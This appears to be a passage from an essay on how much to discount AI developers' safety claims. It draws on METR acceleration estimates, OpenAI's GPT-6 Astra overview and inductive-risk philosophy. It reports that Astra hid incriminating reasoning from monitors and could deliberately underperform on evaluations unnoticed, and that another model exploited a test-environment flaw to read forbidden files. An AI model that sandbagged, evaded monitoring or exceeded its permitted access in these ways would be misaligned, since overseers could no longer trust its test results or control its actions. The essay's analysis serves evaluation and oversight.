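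Comparing this with Anthropic's threshold requires knowing how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR put that share at around 80%, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The increase was 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the lower end of METR's interval and 2.4 at the upper end.

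The best estimate is consistent with Anthropic's judgement, but the upper part of the interval lies above the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher who thought Anthropic had already crossed a threshold, meant the one for "dramatic acceleration", according to thezvi. The two views could differ because much depends on what counts as sustained and on how one separates AI's contribution from that of people and computing power. Such choices justify a large discount on threshold judgements.

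Anthropic's system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher, partly because METR included unreleased models that Anthropic had left out. A company has an ordinary reason to leave unfinished models out of a system card, since the card describes a product. But the unreleased models matter most here, because staff can use them for research before customers see them.

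Anthropic also wrote that Opus 5.5 is far from being able to replace its researchers. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi had complained in July that models now got top marks on Anthropic's autonomy tests, leaving the company "going on vibes". Staff impressions can be wrong in either direction, so a reader should discount them for inaccuracy as well as for bias. In informal polls, employees using the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

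### GPT-6 Astra by the same rule

OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, also opens with an adverse finding, the Critical rating for cyberattacks. Although this rating advertises the model, readers don't need to discount it because outsiders confirmed it.

OpenAI also wrote that Astra was significantly harder to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its safeguards, than GPT-5.6 Sol. It based this partly on "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing", but did not name the outside testers or give their results in the overview. Others can't reproduce the result, so the claim deserves a moderate discount. If OpenAI named the testers, readers could ask how long they had and what they were free to publish. Even if the claim is true, it only compares Astra with Sol, and Astra could still be too easy to jailbreak.

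The admission that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol is probably the most credible part of the overview. OpenAI watches for misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. It found that Astra has more control over that reasoning than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to deliberately do badly on an evaluation, it could do so without the monitors noticing. This admission would not help OpenAI sell Astra, so readers don't need to discount it.

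It also affects how much readers should trust other results. If a model can hide that it is holding back, a low score on a test of a dangerous ability is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. That reply relies partly on the claim about scope, which AISI's result contradicted, so readers should discount it more than the admission.

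The full system card has a change log, which helps readers check the company. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) recorded that it had corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because of a set-up mistake, updated some of its alignment tests, and added Astra's results on the new versions. Without the log, a reader returning to the card in October could not tell which numbers had changed.

### Access, candour and dislike

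The company that trained a model may know it better than anyone else, so discounting its report could discard the best evidence. Whether it does depends on how much the company withholds. Suppose a developer notices 90 of every 100 dangerous abilities in its models but reports only half of those, while an outside evaluator notices 60 and reports them all. Readers then learn of 45 from the developer and 60 from the evaluator. If the developer reported 80% of what it noticed, readers would learn of 72 from it and would do better to rely on the developer.

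METR's work at Anthropic supports part of the objection. METR learned far more about the speed of research from eleven weeks with the company's own data than from ten days of testing from outside. But a reader who discounts Anthropic's verdict can still make full use of Anthropic's data. The discount is a reason to let more people see the data, and the discount shrinks as more people see it.

Another objection is that discounts remove the reward for careful testing, as may happen when doctors discount even rigorous company trials. But a careful developer can shrink every discount in the table, except the one on costly promises, by publishing more or letting others check its work.

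A candid company can look worse than a secretive one. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5, without the extra safeguards it has in normal use, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also reported that during outside testing Mythos 5.1 had used a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. A rival that published nothing on either subject would seem to have a better-behaved model. Readers can correct for this by treating one company's disclosures as a checklist for the others. If Anthropic reports how often its model refuses malicious requests and a rival with a similar product does not, the rival should explain the omission.

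Readers may also apply discounts mainly to companies they already dislike, since words like "moderate" leave room for feelings to affect the size of the discount. A reader who distrusts a company may also count that distrust twice, first in a low opinion of its model and then in a discount on its report. One safeguard is to check whether the discount would stay the same if the companies' names were swapped. Anyone who accepts OpenAI's admission about monitoring but dismisses Anthropic's higher misalignment rating as public relations should be able to point to a difference between the two cases other than the company. Another safeguard is to list the weaknesses in one's own case, as helped the negotiators in Babcock and Loewenstein's experiments, including whatever the company did to make its claim easier to check.

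Swapping names works less well when the companies have behaved differently in the past. A reader can fairly apply a larger discount to a company with a poor record if that record concerns the same kind of claim. For example, Anthropic's withdrawn pledge is a fair reason to discount another promise from the company more heavily.

### Belief and the proof needed to act

Some readers will think the discount should grow with the harm a wrong "safe" verdict could do. They might accept a developer's word that its model rarely gets recipes wrong, but not that it can't help someone start a pandemic.

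Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

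Rudner's argument concerns how much evidence to demand before accepting a claim. A chemist's test for poison in a drug is equally accurate whether the drug will be given to patients or thrown away. Likewise, the harm a model could do does not change how often its developer passes dangerous models. That harm should therefore affect how much evidence a reader requires before agreeing to a release, but not how much the developer's verdict changes her belief about the model's safety.

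Suppose that a favourable verdict from an interested tester leaves her 89% confident that a model is safe, as in the earlier example, and 11% worried that it is not. Let the cost of needlessly delaying a safe model be 1, and the cost of releasing a dangerous one be *L*. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, release has the lower expected cost when

*p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × 1, or *p* < 1 ÷ (1 + *L*)

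If the danger is a run of faulty invoices and *L* is 5, she should accept any risk below about 17%, so 11% is low enough. If the danger is a pandemic and *L* is 1,000, she should accept no more than about 0.1%, so she should ask for much more evidence. Her belief is the same in both cases. If she had also lowered her confidence because a pandemic would be terrible, she would have counted the harm twice.

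The two questions are harder to keep apart when the company has already combined them. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research, including how scientists describe their data. One of her examples is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Over the years, groups of pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about how many showed tumours. A later re-examination sponsored by the paper industry counted fewer, though pathologists had also revised their criteria by then. Anyone classifying a borderline slide has to decide whether a missed tumour or a false alarm would be worse.

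An AI developer makes similar decisions when it classifies an ambiguous incident as minor or reports that a model falls below a threshold. In a later book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas accepts that values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but not that they may replace evidence. By that standard, a developer would be using values properly if it demanded stronger proof of safety because the danger was great, but not if it judged a model safe because it needed the sales.

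The developer has set the standard of proof, although outsiders would bear most of the harm. The statement "We treat the model as lacking CB-2 capabilities" combines an estimate of the danger with a decision about how much doubt to tolerate. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, replying to Rudner in 1956, proposed that scientists leave such decisions to others and report only how probable a hypothesis is. No developer can do this perfectly, because even a probability depends on earlier choices about the data. But a developer that gave a range, such as a 5% to 20% chance that its model has crossed the threshold, would let a regulator, a hospital and a games company each apply its own standard.

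Great harm can still justify a larger discount indirectly. A company has more reason to avoid a finding of danger that would force it to delay its most profitable model than one that would require a week's work. The discount should depend on how much the company would lose from the finding, which often, but not always, rises with the harm to the public. Even a very serious danger may give the company little reason to misjudge it if the harm falls entirely on outsiders and no rule obliges the company to act.
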